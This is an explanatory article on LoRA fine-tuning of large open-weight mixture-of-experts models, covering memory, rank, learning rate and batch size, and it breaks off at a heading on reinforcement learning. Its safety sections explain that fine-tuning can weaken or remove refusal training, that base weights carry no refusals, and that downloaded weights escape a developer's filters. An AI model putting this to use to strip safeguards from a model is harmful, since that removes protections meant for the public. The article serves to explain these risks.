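# LoRA fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on large open-weight models: what they can teach, and how well safety training survives

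## Open-weight models, fine-tuning and safety training

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change. Well-known examples include Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and Moonshot AI's Kimi. ChatGPT and Claude run on closed models, which people can reach only through a website, an app or a programming interface. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, usually on a small amount of data, to make it better at a particular job, such as sorting a hospital's records or writing code in a company's in-house language. Developers use the same kind of training to make models refuse dangerous requests. Anyone who fine-tunes an open-weight model therefore changes the same parameters that hold its safety behaviour, and may weaken that behaviour by accident or remove it on purpose.

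### How a model gets its abilities

A large language model takes in text and gives a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. To write an answer, the software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The model computes the probabilities through many layers of multiplication and addition, using numbers called parameters, or weights. Facts, grammar, coding skill and refusals are all stored in this one set of numbers, with no separate part for safety that a developer could lock.

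Pretraining gives the parameters their first useful values. They start out random. The developer runs enormous amounts of text through the model, and after each batch an algorithm shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the true next token more probable. In symbols, it reduces the loss

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the parameters and $x_t$ for the token at position $t$. For Kimi K2, a model that Moonshot released in July 2025, the text came to 15.5 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics and reference material, according to the Kimi Team (2025), in *Kimi K2*. What comes out of pretraining is a base model, and a base model only continues text. Give it a question and it may answer, or it may write five more questions, because exam papers look like that too.

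Post-training turns the base model into one that answers prompts. It consists mostly of supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (RL), the same two methods people use to adapt open-weight models at home or at work.

In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example answers. Suppose the prompt is "What is 17 times 6?" and the example answer is "17 times 6 is 102." Training uses the same loss as pretraining but usually counts only the answer's tokens, so each step makes that sentence slightly more probable after that question. Someone has to supply the answer first, and the model learns its wording and tone as well as the arithmetic.

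RL needs only a way to score answers, not an example answer. The model gets the same prompt and writes, say, four answers, called rollouts. A small program gives a reward of 1 to any rollout that ends in 102 and 0 to the rest. If one of the four is right, the average reward is 0.25, so the right rollout has an advantage of +0.75 over the average and each wrong one has −0.25. Training raises the probability of the tokens in the right rollout and lowers it for tokens in the wrong ones, in proportion to those advantages. If all four are right, or all four wrong, every advantage is zero, and with this simple version of the method the model learns nothing from the prompt. RL therefore works best on problems that the model solves some of the time.

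Essays are harder to score than arithmetic. The Kimi Team used automatic checks where answers were verifiable, and for other tasks had the model grade its own outputs against written criteria. They also built a large pipeline that generated demonstrations of tool use in simulated and real environments.

### Dense and mixture-of-experts models

Most of the large open-weight models of 2026 use only some of their parameters for each token, whereas a dense model uses all of them. This difference affects almost every practical decision about training these models.

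Language models are stacks of similar layers, and a component called the feed-forward block usually holds a large share of each layer's parameters. Sebastian Raschka, a researcher who writes about model architectures, describes a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model as one that replaces this single block with many feed-forward blocks, called experts. A router in each layer picks a few experts to process each token. An MoE model therefore has both a total parameter count and a smaller count of active parameters, the ones used to process any one token.

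Kimi K2 has 1.04 trillion parameters, of which about 32 billion are active for each token. Sixty of its 61 layers contain 384 experts each, plus one shared expert that every token passes through. Moonshot followed the design of an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, in which each expert consists of three matrices. In K2 each matrix is 7,168 by 2,048, so an expert has about 44 million parameters. The 384 experts in each of the 60 layers total 1.01 trillion parameters, which is nearly the whole model. For each token, the router picks eight experts per layer. Together with the shared expert, these account for about 24 billion active parameters. The attention blocks and the other parts that every token uses supply the remaining 8 billion or so.

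The Kimi Team designed K2 to leave 97 per cent of its parameters idle for each token because, in small-scale experiments, models with more experts reached a lower loss for the same computation. The experiments held the active parameters fixed and varied the total number of experts. To reach one particular loss, a model with eight times as many experts as it activates needed 1.69 times as much computation as a model with 48 times as many, which is K2's ratio.

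Computation per token scales with the number of active parameters, but the machine must hold every parameter in memory because the next token may be routed to any expert. At 16 bits per parameter, K2's weights take up about 2.1 terabytes before training begins.

### The open-weight models of late 2026

The table lists selected models with at least 35 billion parameters. Most of the sizes come from Raschka's *Percent Active Parameters per Token*, and the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro comes from the fact sheets in Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*. The sizes of the two newest trillion-parameter models come from Maier's *Le Chonk on the Scales* (2026) and EconoTimes' *Amazon Opens Amazon Ergo Weights* (2026).

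| Model | Developer | Total parameters | Active per token | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 35B-A3B | Alibaba | 35 billion | 3 billion | April 2026 |
| Kolibri-1 | Aleph Alpha | 78 billion | 3.5 billion | October 2026 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | OpenAI | 117 billion | 5.1 billion | August 2025 |
| Command A+ | Cohere | 218 billion | 25 billion | May 2026 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | DeepSeek | 284 billion | 13 billion | April 2026 |
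| MiniMax M3 | MiniMax | 428 billion | 23 billion | June 2026 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | NVIDIA | 550 billion | 55 billion | June 2026 |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | 744 billion | 40 billion | June 2026 |
| Muse Spark Open | Meta | 816 billion | 42 billion | October 2026 |
| Inkling | Thinking Machines Lab | 975 billion | 41 billion | July 2026 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot | 1 trillion | 32 billion | April 2026 |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral | 1.05 trillion | 49 billion | October 2026 |
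| Ergo | Amazon | 1.1 trillion | 55 billion | December 2026 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | DeepSeek | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | April 2026 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | November 2026 |

All of these are MoE models, with between 3 and 12 per cent of their parameters active. Developers still release dense models, but they are smaller. The largest dense model among the entries in Raschka's gallery from September to late November 2026 has 33 billion parameters. Total size can also mislead, since GPT-OSS 120B activates fewer parameters per token than a dense model of 8 billion but needs about fifteen times the memory.

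Developers already routinely train open-weight models further. Kimi K3.1 Pro is a post-trained version of Kimi K3. In September 2026, the company Fireworks released Ember-1, a version of K3 it had trained to reason more briefly. In November, Nous Research published a supervised fine-tune of Alibaba's 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.8.

An open-weight release provides a model's weights, but *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) reserves the term "open source" for releases that also include the training data and code. Very few large models meet that standard. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that supplied the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. As a result, fine-tuners usually can't simply look up the developer's safety examples and mix them back into their own training.

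### How far they trail closed models

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap between open-weight and closed models in days. It counts back from the day each major open-weight model's weights were released to the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on 4 November 2026. Its lag grows with each passing day, so by 3 December, when it still led the open-weight models, it was 93 days behind. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Earlier flagships had similar lags at release, with Llama 3.1 405B 71 days behind in 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 130 days behind in early 2025. Since Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters and the top open-weight score, every open-weight model with a trillion parameters or fewer was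 at least three months behind on this index.

Epoch AI, a research group, found that open-weight models have lagged the leading models by an average of four months since January 2026. On the group's capability index, the gap was about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Both figures may make the open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months on tests with private ones. A developer can train towards a public test, knowingly or not. Results that Amazon (2026) published with Ergo fit this pattern. On DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 77.9 and the closed Claude Opus 5.5 scored 71.3. On software tasks from Amazon's own businesses, which it had kept out of training, Kimi fell to 58.6 and Opus rose to 85.3. Ergo's own score on Amazon's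 tasks deserves some suspicion, but Amazon had no obvious reason to favour Opus over Kimi. Still, two benchmarks can differ in many ways besides secrecy, and Kimi trailed Opus by 25 points on a third benchmark in the same announcement, Terminal-Bench Science.

For safety, the lag in dangerous skills matters more than the average lag. In July 2026, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), put the gap on cyberattack tasks at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used Epoch's data to estimate a slightly longer lag for Z.ai's GLM-5.3. By late autumn, the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well on three new simulated networks as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably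 to Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

### What safety training consists of

Safety training is the part of post-training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and otherwise behave acceptably. The details vary by developer, and many developers publish few of them, but the usual components are well known.

Safety training starts with a written policy on what the model should refuse, answer or handle with care. Staff or other models then write example conversations that follow the policy, and the developer uses them for supervised fine-tuning. Some examples show the model refusing a dangerous request, such as one for help with a nerve agent. Others show it giving a plain, useful answer to a harmless question, such as how to kill a frozen computer process, because a model trained only on refusals starts refusing anything that sounds alarming.

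RL usually follows. People, or a model applying the written policy, compare pairs of answers and mark the better one. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements, and uses its score as the reward in place of the arithmetic checker's result described above. Meanwhile, testers look for prompts that still produce behaviour the training was meant to prevent, and the developer adds them to the next round. The same process also trains behaviour that has little to do with refusing, such as admitting uncertainty, responding well to a user in distress, or not deleting files an agent wasn't asked to touch.

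Safety training changes which replies the model is likely to produce, but has much less effect on the knowledge stored in its weights. After safety training, the model's reply to the nerve-agent request is by far most likely to open with a refusal, yet most of the chemistry from pretraining is still in the weights. Some developers separately filter dangerous text out before pretraining. Moonshot published the base model of Kimi K2 alongside the post-trained one, so anyone who wanted K2 without the refusals that post-training adds could start from the base model, although they would have to teach it to follow instructions themselves.

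Open-weight models also differ in how safe they are before fine-tuning. GLM-5.2 was a few months behind the leading closed models in capability and much further behind in safety, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. A high rate of harmful answers after fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence that fine-tuning weakened a model's safety training, unless the rate before fine-tuning is also known.

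### What changes when the weights are public

A company that serves a closed model can add protections around it, so safety training is one layer among several. Anthropic, for example, runs automated systems that screen queries for signs of hacking or work on biological weapons, and it can close the accounts of people who send them, according to a *Media Monitor* (2026) summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. If safety training fails on some prompt, a filter may still catch the request or the reply, and the company may find a pattern across many requests in its records.

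Downloaded weights come with none of those layers. The person who runs the model decides whether to add a filter, and the developer sees neither the prompts nor the answers. A company that finds a flaw in a model it serves can fix the model or the filter for every user at once, or switch the model off. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a better version and take down the old one, but copies already downloaded don't change. AISI also notes that users can remove the safeguards from an openly released model and that the developer can't recall it.

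In practice the distinction is less sharp. Many people use open-weight models through a hosting company, which can filter and keep records much as Anthropic does. Some developers also restrict use through licences. Kimi K3.1 Pro and Muse Spark Open, for example, have their own licences, while several rivals use the permissive MIT or Apache licences. A licence gives the developer grounds to sue a firm that breaks it, but it doesn't stop an anonymous user who has a copy of the weights.

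People who hold the weights can also do more than chat with the model. They can read and alter its internal activity while it runs, and train it on whatever they like. Some closed developers sell fine-tuning as a service, but they keep the resulting weights on their own machines and can inspect the training data first. Someone with open weights can train the model without anyone else knowing.

Fine-tuning can use far less data than pretraining. Ten million tokens, about as much text as a hundred novels, would make a substantial fine-tuning set, while Kimi K2 was pretrained on 1.5 million times as much. Memory is the harder constraint. The weights of a trillion-parameter model fill two terabytes, and updating all of them takes several times that much memory. Most people who train models of this size therefore use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small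 added set.

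## Setting up a LoRA fine-tune

LoRA trains a small set of weights, called an adapter, which consists of a pair of thin matrices beside each large weight matrix. Simple arithmetic gives the memory and computation a run needs, and a rougher estimate of how much the adapter can learn. The right settings are harder to determine, and papers from 2026 still disagree about the most important one, the learning rate.

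### The update

Take one weight matrix $W$, which turns a list of $d_{\text{in}}$ numbers into a list of $d_{\text{out}}$ numbers. Full fine-tuning may change every entry. LoRA keeps $W$ fixed and puts

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

in its place. The matrix $A$ has $r$ rows and $d_{\text{in}}$ columns, and $B$ has $d_{\text{out}}$ rows and $r$ columns, so their product has the same shape as $W$. The rank $r$ is a small whole number, usually between 1 and 256. The scaling factor $\alpha$ is a constant that the user picks before training, commonly 16 or 32, and the fraction $\alpha/r$ sets how strongly the adapter counts.

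LoRA trains fewer parameters because $A$ and $B$ are much smaller than the matrix they adapt. An 8,192 by 8,192 matrix has 67 million entries, while $A$ and $B$ together have $r(d_{\text{in}} + d_{\text{out}})$, which is 524,288 at rank 32, or less than one per cent as many. This makes the adapter less flexible, because $A$ reduces the input to $r$ numbers and $B$ computes the correction from those numbers alone.

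Before training, the software fills $A$ with small random numbers and $B$ with zeros. The product $BA$ is then zero, so training starts from exactly the original model. Random numbers in both matrices would add noise to every layer before the adapter had learned anything. Zeros in both would be worse, because the adapter would never move. To see why, write $G$ for the gradient of the loss with respect to $W'$, meaning how much the loss would change if each entry of $W'$ moved a little. The chain rule gives

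$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial B} = \frac{\alpha}{r}\,G A^{\top}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial A} = \frac{\alpha}{r}\,B^{\top} G .$$

The gradient of each LoRA matrix has the other matrix as a factor, so if both start at zero, both gradients are zero. If $A$ starts random and $B$ starts at zero, $B$ gets a useful gradient on the first step, and updates to $A$ begin to affect the model's output once $B$ has grown. The effective step size therefore rises during a run, as John Schulman explains in Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (September 2025).

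Most fine-tuning runs use the Adam optimiser or its variant AdamW, which keep two running averages for every parameter they train, one of its recent gradients and one of their squares. LoRA trains only $A$ and $B$, so only they need gradients and averages. The software never has to build $G$, which appears in the formulas above and is as large as $W$. For a single token, $G$ is the product of two vectors, $\bar{y}x^{\top}$, where $x$ is the input to the matrix and $\bar{y}$ is the gradient at its output. The software can therefore compute $GA^{\top}$ as $\bar{y}(Ax)^{\top}$, where $Ax$ has only $r$ entries.

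The frozen weights still have to stay in memory during training, because tokens pass forward through them and the error signal passes back through them to reach the adapters in earlier layers. When training ends, the user can add $\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$ to $W$ once and run the result at the same speed as the original model. The user can also keep the adapter in a separate file, which lets one server hold a single copy of the base model and many adapters for different customers.

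### Memory for a 70-billion-parameter model

Meta's Llama 3 70B, a dense model, makes a convenient example. It has 80 layers, each with seven large weight matrices.

| Matrix | Inputs | Outputs | Adapter parameters per unit of rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention query | 8,192 | 8,192 | 16,384 |
| Attention key | 8,192 | 1,024 | 9,216 |
| Attention value | 8,192 | 1,024 | 9,216 |
| Attention output | 8,192 | 8,192 | 16,384 |
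| Feed-forward gate | 8,192 | 28,672 | 36,864 |
| Feed-forward up | 8,192 | 28,672 | 36,864 |
| Feed-forward down | 28,672 | 8,192 | 36,864 |
| One layer | | | 161,792 |

Across the model's 80 layers, the adapter has 12.9 million parameters for each unit of rank. That is 414 million parameters at rank 32, about 0.6 per cent of the model, and 3.3 billion at rank 256.

For full fine-tuning, Li, Zhang and Giannakis (2026), in *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models*, give a common rule of thumb of 16 GB of GPU memory per billion parameters, or 16 bytes each. One usual way to arrive at 16 is two bytes for the weight, two for its gradient, four for a more precise copy of the weight and eight for Adam's two averages. Applying the same 16 bytes to a rank-32 adapter gives these totals for the 70-billion-parameter model:

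| | Full fine-tuning | LoRA on 16-bit weights | LoRA on 4-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base weights | 140 GB | 140 GB | 36 GB |
| Gradients of the base weights | 140 GB | none | none |
| Precise copy and Adam averages | 840 GB | none | none |
| Adapter with its gradients and averages | none | 7 GB | 7 GB |
| Total | 1,120 GB | 147 GB | 43 GB |

At 80 GB per GPU, those totals require fourteen GPUs for full fine-tuning, two for LoRA on 16-bit weights and one for LoRA on 4-bit weights. The first two barely fit, and none of the totals includes activations, the intermediate results that the backward pass needs, which grow with the length and number of the training examples.

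Published memory totals vary with the precision used for each part. According to Li and colleagues, the original LoRA work reported that memory use on GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, fell from 1.2 TB to 350 GB. The 350 GB is exactly two bytes per frozen weight, but the rule of thumb would have put full fine-tuning at 2.8 TB. LoRA therefore cuts memory use on a 70-billion-parameter model by a factor of three to eight, depending on how much memory full fine-tuning would have needed.

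### LoRA on 4-bit weights

Once LoRA has removed the gradients and the averages, the frozen weights take up nearly all the remaining memory. In *QLoRA*, Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues (2023) stored those weights in 4 bits instead of 16 and fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter Llama on one 48 GB GPU. They estimated that ordinary 16-bit fine-tuning of the same model would need more than 780 GB.

Four bits allow only sixteen values. Pretrained weights mostly follow a bell curve around zero, so the method spaces the sixteen values to match that curve, with more of them near zero, where most weights lie. Each block of 64 weights has its own scale, so an unusually large weight reduces precision only within its block. Storing a 32-bit scale for every 64 weights would add half a bit per weight. Quantising the scales as well cuts this to 0.127 bits, which saves about 3 GB on a 65-billion-parameter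 model.

The 4-bit values are used only for storage. Each time a layer runs, the software converts its weights back to 16 bits, multiplies the input by them, and discards the converted copy. The adapter stays at 16 bits. Training never changes the base weights, so the 4-bit format doesn't need to be precise enough to record small updates.

Dettmers and colleagues also measured memory use for a 7-billion-parameter model with one example per batch. The 4-bit weights took about 5 GB and the LoRA parameters 26 MB. Gradients passing between layers took 567 MB, which fell to about 18 MB per sequence with gradient checkpointing, which discards intermediate results and recomputes them when needed. Because the LoRA parameters take up so little of the total, choosing a very low rank to save memory is usually not worthwhile, at least on a dense model.

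Their claim that 4-bit storage doesn't reduce quality rests on comparisons with full fine-tuning, mostly on models of up to 3 billion parameters, plus one of 7 billion. They had no fully fine-tuned 65-billion-parameter model to compare with. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained small models on as many invented facts as the models could hold, then quantised them. At 8 bits the models lost nothing, but at 4 bits the facts they retained fell from about 2 bits per parameter to 0.7. This gives some reason for caution, although the test used a different 4-bit method and was harsh because the models were filled to capacity. Anyone training on 4-bit weights should score the quantised base model before fine-tuning, or they may blame the adapter for damage done by quantisation.

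### Two thirds of the computation

LoRA also skips about a third of the arithmetic in full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines Lab derives this by counting the operations for one token on a square weight matrix $W$ of width $N$. The forward pass computes $y = Wx$, which takes $N^2$ multiplications and additions. The backward pass takes another $N^2$ to compute $\bar{x} = W^{\top}\bar{y}$, which sends the error signal to the previous layer. Full fine-tuning takes $N^2$ more to compute the gradient of $W$, $\bar{y}x^{\top}$, which LoRA doesn't need.

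LoRA needs the first two steps and omits the third. It adds a forward pass and two backward steps for each of the two thin matrices, at $Nr$ operations apiece, so the ratio is

$$\frac{2N^2 + 6Nr}{3N^2} = \frac{2}{3} + \frac{2r}{N}.$$

For a width of 8,192, this is 0.67 at rank 32 and 0.73 at rank 256. Gradient checkpointing adds roughly one more forward pass to both methods and raises the low-rank figure to about three quarters. The calculation leaves out attention between tokens, which takes the same amount of compute with either method and can be large for long texts.

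LoRA needs a third less arithmetic than full fine-tuning, but it may not cut training time by as much. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) timed both methods on Qwen3 models at the company Baseten, using eight H200 GPUs, and a step took almost the same time with either. The GPUs ran at a low-teens percentage of their peak speed at most, partly because the team had split even the smallest model across all eight, so arithmetic probably wasn't the bottleneck. On most hardware, then, the dependable reason to use LoRA is that it saves memory.

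### Which layers to adapt

The original 2021 LoRA paper put adapters only on the attention matrices, and many projects did the same. Later work has consistently favoured putting them on every large matrix. Dettmers and colleagues found in 2023 that a 7-billion-parameter Llama matched full fine-tuning only with adapters on all the linear layers, while changing the rank made no difference.

Thinking Machines Lab tested the effect of placement by comparing adapters of similar size on Llama 3.1 8B. A rank-256 adapter on the attention matrices (0.25 billion parameters) learned clearly less well than a rank-128 adapter on the feed-forward matrices (0.24 billion). Adding attention adapters to the feed-forward ones brought no further gain. The company saw the same pattern on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which each expert needs its own adapter.

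Its explanation is tentative. Early in fine-tuning, a step on one example changes the model's answer to another in proportion to how well the two examples' gradients align. Layers with more parameters contribute more to that alignment. An adapter should therefore behave much like full fine-tuning at first if it covers the largest layers, but not if it leaves them out.

Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, found a similar gap when they trained adapters to memorise random tokens. On a model of 2.2 million parameters, feed-forward adapters stored 3.06 bits per trainable parameter, and attention adapters of about the same size stored 2.03. On Qwen2.5 0.5B, they stored 2.27 and 0.53 respectively. These models are tiny, but the result agrees with those from larger models. On the 70-billion-parameter example, an attention-only adapter would also have less than a third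 of the parameters at a given rank.

### Rank

In its main supervised experiments, Thinking Machines Lab trained Llama 3 models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters for one pass through two public datasets, Tulu 3 for following instructions and OpenThoughts 3 for reasoning. It tried ranks from 1 to 512 and searched for the best learning rate in every case. High-rank adapters and full fine-tuning had nearly the same loss curve, falling linearly with the logarithm of the number of steps. Low-rank adapters followed that curve at first, then fell behind, sooner at lower ranks. On the 1-billion-parameter model, high-rank LoRA did slightly better than full fine-tuning on one dataset and slightly worse on the other.

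The company runs a LoRA training service, Tinker, so it has an interest in this result. O'Neill and colleagues provide a useful check, using nine dense models from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters and four datasets from Baseten's customers. Full fine-tuning reached an equal or lower loss in all 72 matched comparisons, but the margins were small. LoRA at rank 64 achieved a median of 98 per cent of the improvement from full fine-tuning. LoRA seems to come very close to full fine-tuning on jobs of this size, with a slight but consistent shortfall.

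They then varied the rank on Qwen3 models of 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, training once on each of 5,000 examples. Compared with rank 64, rank 8 raised the loss by 0.006 to 0.010 nats per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits), and rank 32 raised it by less than 0.003. Rank 128 lowered the loss by less than 0.001 at best. They used the same learning rate for every rank, so part of the small gap at rank 8 may come from a learning rate that didn't suit it.

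Recommended default ranks vary more than these results do. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to applying the study of the same name in the company's training software, recommends rank 256 for supervised fine-tuning. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Primer* gives a default of 32 and recommends higher ranks for large datasets. Rank 256 makes sense for big general-purpose datasets like Tulu 3, but for a few thousand examples of a single task it mostly increases the file size. RL needs much lower ranks still.

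There are also dozens of modified versions of LoRA, many with large reported gains. *Learning Rate Matters* (Lee, Ko and colleagues, 2026) compared nine of them with plain LoRA on models from 0.6 billion to 13 billion parameters, tuning the learning rate for each. All ten methods finished within one or two percentage points of each other. Of the 64 earlier papers on such variants that the team reviewed, 46 had used a fixed learning rate. A beginner can safely start with plain LoRA and spend the effort on tuning it.

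### Learning rate

The learning rate sets the size of the step the optimiser takes after each batch. If it's too small, the model barely learns in the time available, and if it's too large, the loss jumps about or explodes. According to Thinking Machines Lab, people who move from full fine-tuning to LoRA often keep their old learning rate, get poor results and conclude that LoRA works badly.

The company recommends multiplying the full fine-tuning learning rate by ten. It tested 14 Llama and Qwen models on Tulu 3 and found a best-fitting multiplier of 9.8, with no clear dependence on model size. For short runs of up to about 100 steps, a multiplier closer to 15 seemed to work better, since $B$ has little time to grow. The company admits that it can't explain why the multiplier is about ten. Its attempt at a theory predicts a multiplier equal to the model's width divided by $2\alpha$, which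 would be 128 for the 70-billion-parameter example.

O'Neill and colleagues got a multiplier of about 33. Their best LoRA learning rate was 0.001 at every size from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters, against about 0.00003 for full fine-tuning. They tried rates roughly three times apart, so their 33 is only about one step from Thinking Machines' 10. They also lowered the learning rate gradually over each run, whereas Thinking Machines held it constant. When O'Neill and colleagues held it constant on Qwen3 8B, the loss at 0.001 got worse in all six comparisons, while 0.0003 did about as well as before. A constant schedule therefore favours a lower LoRA rate, which probably explains some of the gap.

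Two other papers from 2026 suggest that the multiplier comes from the usual choice of $\alpha$ and starting values, and isn't built into LoRA. Chen, Villar and Hayou (2026), in *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning*, worked out how the best rate should change with rank. Write $s$ for the multiplier in front of $BA$, $n$ for the width of the model and $\eta$ for the learning rate. With the usual start, $A$ random and $B$ zero, one training step changes a wide layer's output by an amount that grows as $\eta^2 s r n$. To keep that change the same size at every rank and width, the learning rate should follow

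$$\eta \propto \frac{1}{\sqrt{s\,r\,n}}.$$

If $s$ is $\alpha/r$ with a constant $\alpha$, the rank cancels and one learning rate works for all ranks. Consistent with this, Thinking Machines Lab found that the best learning rate changed by less than a factor of two between rank 4 and rank 512. Some software keeps $s$ constant instead. The best learning rate is then inversely proportional to the square root of the rank, so quadrupling the rank halves it. Chen and colleagues saw both patterns in supervised runs on language models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters.

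The formula also predicts that the rate falls as models get wider. O'Neill's team found a flat 0.001, but they could easily have missed the fall because they searched in threefold steps. Over their range of widths, from 1,024 for the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 to 5,120 for the 32-billion one, the formula predicts a fall by a factor of only about 2.2.

When Chen and colleagues swapped the starting values, making $B$ random and $A$ zero, and used a constant $s$, the best LoRA learning rate was close to the full fine-tuning rate on most models. People planning a full fine-tune can therefore search for its learning rate using LoRA on smaller, cheaper hardware.

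*The Hidden Power of Scaling Factor in LoRA Optimization* (2026) finds a similar result by changing $\alpha$. With $\alpha$ at 16, Llama 3 1B again needed about ten times the full fine-tuning learning rate. As $\alpha$ rose, the best rate fell and the best loss improved. At ordinary full fine-tuning rates, the best $\alpha$ was 256 or more and grew with the square root of the rank. Thinking Machines Lab agrees that raising $\alpha$ isn't quite the same as raising the learning rate, because it also changes how fast $A$ moves away from its starting values, but it could not improve on $\alpha = 32$ in its trials. O'Neill and colleagues also found 32 best, but they tried only 16, 32 and 64, all at a learning rate of 0.001. They never paired a very large $\alpha$ with a small rate, and the best choice of $\alpha$ remains unsettled.

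A learning rate is therefore only meaningful together with the $\alpha$, starting values and schedule used with it. Taking all four from one source and then trying learning rates three times higher and lower is an easy way to guard against a poor choice. The lower rate is more worth trying on large models. At a learning rate of 0.003, Llama 3.1 8B ended up worse than the untrained model in all 16 of O'Neill's runs, while smaller models often avoided this. The largest dense models in the study had 32 billion parameters.

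### Batch size

The batch size is the number of examples used in each training step. Thinking Machines Lab trained on 10,000 examples from OpenThoughts 3 at several batch sizes and found that LoRA's performance fell more than full fine-tuning's as the batch size grew. At 32 examples the gap was small and shrank during training, but at larger sizes it persisted. Raising the rank didn't help, so the company attributes the gap to training a product of two matrices rather than to a shortage of parameters. Both methods did best with small batches. Based on these results, Hugging Face advises keeping the batch size under 32.

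*Beware of the Batch Size* (Lee and Lee, 2026) found that accuracy peaked at an intermediate batch size, so smaller is not always better. The study trained Llama 2 7B on 100,000 maths examples and tuned the learning rate separately for each batch size. Batch size alone could shift accuracy by more than ten percentage points. This explained why two LoRA variants, PiSSA and MiLoRA, which start the adapter from opposite parts of the weight matrix, had each been reported as the better method on the same tests. PiSSA did better with large batches and MiLoRA with small ones, and each had been tested at a batch size that favoured it. Plain LoRA at its own best batch size beat both.

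The best batch size depended mostly on the amount of data, with larger datasets tolerating larger batches. Rank hardly affected it, and neither did moving from 7 billion to 13 billion parameters. Lee and Lee therefore recommend finding the batch size on a small model with a low rank, but with the whole dataset. Nobody has checked whether this works for models with 70 billion parameters.

In timings by O'Neill and colleagues, one pass through the data took the same time, within 10 per cent, for any batch size from 8 to 64, because smaller batches meant more steps but shorter ones. A larger batch means fewer updates for the same data, which explains some of its disadvantage.

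### How much an adapter can hold

Rank sets how many parameters the adapter has, and a rough calculation shows whether that is enough for a given dataset. Thinking Machines Lab uses Allen-Zhu and Li's figure of about 2 bits of capacity per neural network parameter. It estimates how much the model has to learn by using the training loss, which is typically about 1 bit per token for text. The total loss over the first pass through the data is an upper limit on the number of bits needed to memorise the dataset.

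For the 70-billion-parameter example at rank 32, the adapter's 414 million parameters could hold about 830 million bits, or roughly 830 million tokens of training answers. The *LoRA Primer* suggests a more cautious rule of at least one adapter parameter per answer token, which lowers the limit to 414 million tokens. A fine-tuning set of ten million tokens is far below either limit, and even a rank-1 adapter would be large enough for it. No practical rank would be enough for a pretraining corpus of several trillion tokens.

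Both figures in the estimate are unreliable, and they err in opposite directions. Memorising a dataset word for word takes more capacity than learning what is useful in it, so 1 bit per token overstates the need. The 2 bits per parameter come from models that Allen-Zhu and Li trained from scratch on invented biographies, with each fact appearing about 1,000 times. When each fact appeared 100 times, the figure fell to 1 bit. A typical fine-tune shows each example only once or twice, so an adapter will store much less per parameter.

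Tan and colleagues have since directly measured how much information LoRA adapters store. They trained on sequences of 64 random tokens, with each sequence containing exactly 704 bits of information. Random tokens contain no patterns, so if a trained model can encode a sequence in fewer than 704 bits, it must have stored the difference. On their 2.2-million-parameter model, LoRA adapters stored between 2.0 and 3.4 bits per parameter, with the highest figure at rank 16, and full fine-tuning stored 3.95. Rank-1 adapters on Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters stored 2.0 to 2.5. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) estimated 3.6 bits per parameter for whole GPT-style models.

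So 2 bits is a reasonable figure for an adapter's capacity, and slightly conservative at higher ranks. It is a ceiling because the longest of these runs showed the adapter each sequence tens of thousands of times. The estimate is a poor guide to small differences between ranks, as Baseten's results show. A rank-8 adapter on an 8-billion-parameter model has more than 20 million parameters, and the two datasets in that test had about 1 million and 15 million answer tokens. By this estimate rank 8 was enough for both datasets, but rank 64 did slightly better on each.

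The learning curve is a better guide once training has begun. If the adapter is too small for the data, the loss keeps falling, but more slowly than in a higher-rank run on the same data, and the gap widens with time. With the usual $\alpha/r$ scaling, runs at different ranks and the same learning rate start out almost identical. The Thinking Machines researchers saw so little difference that they worried a bug was making their code ignore the rank. Because the early curves match, a short test can compare two ranks. If rank 32 and rank 128 overlap early and separate later, the smaller adapter is running out of capacity. If both lag behind full fine-tuning by the same amount, more rank is unlikely to help, and the learning rate, batch size or choice of layers is a more likely cause.

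## Running reinforcement learning through a LoRA adapter

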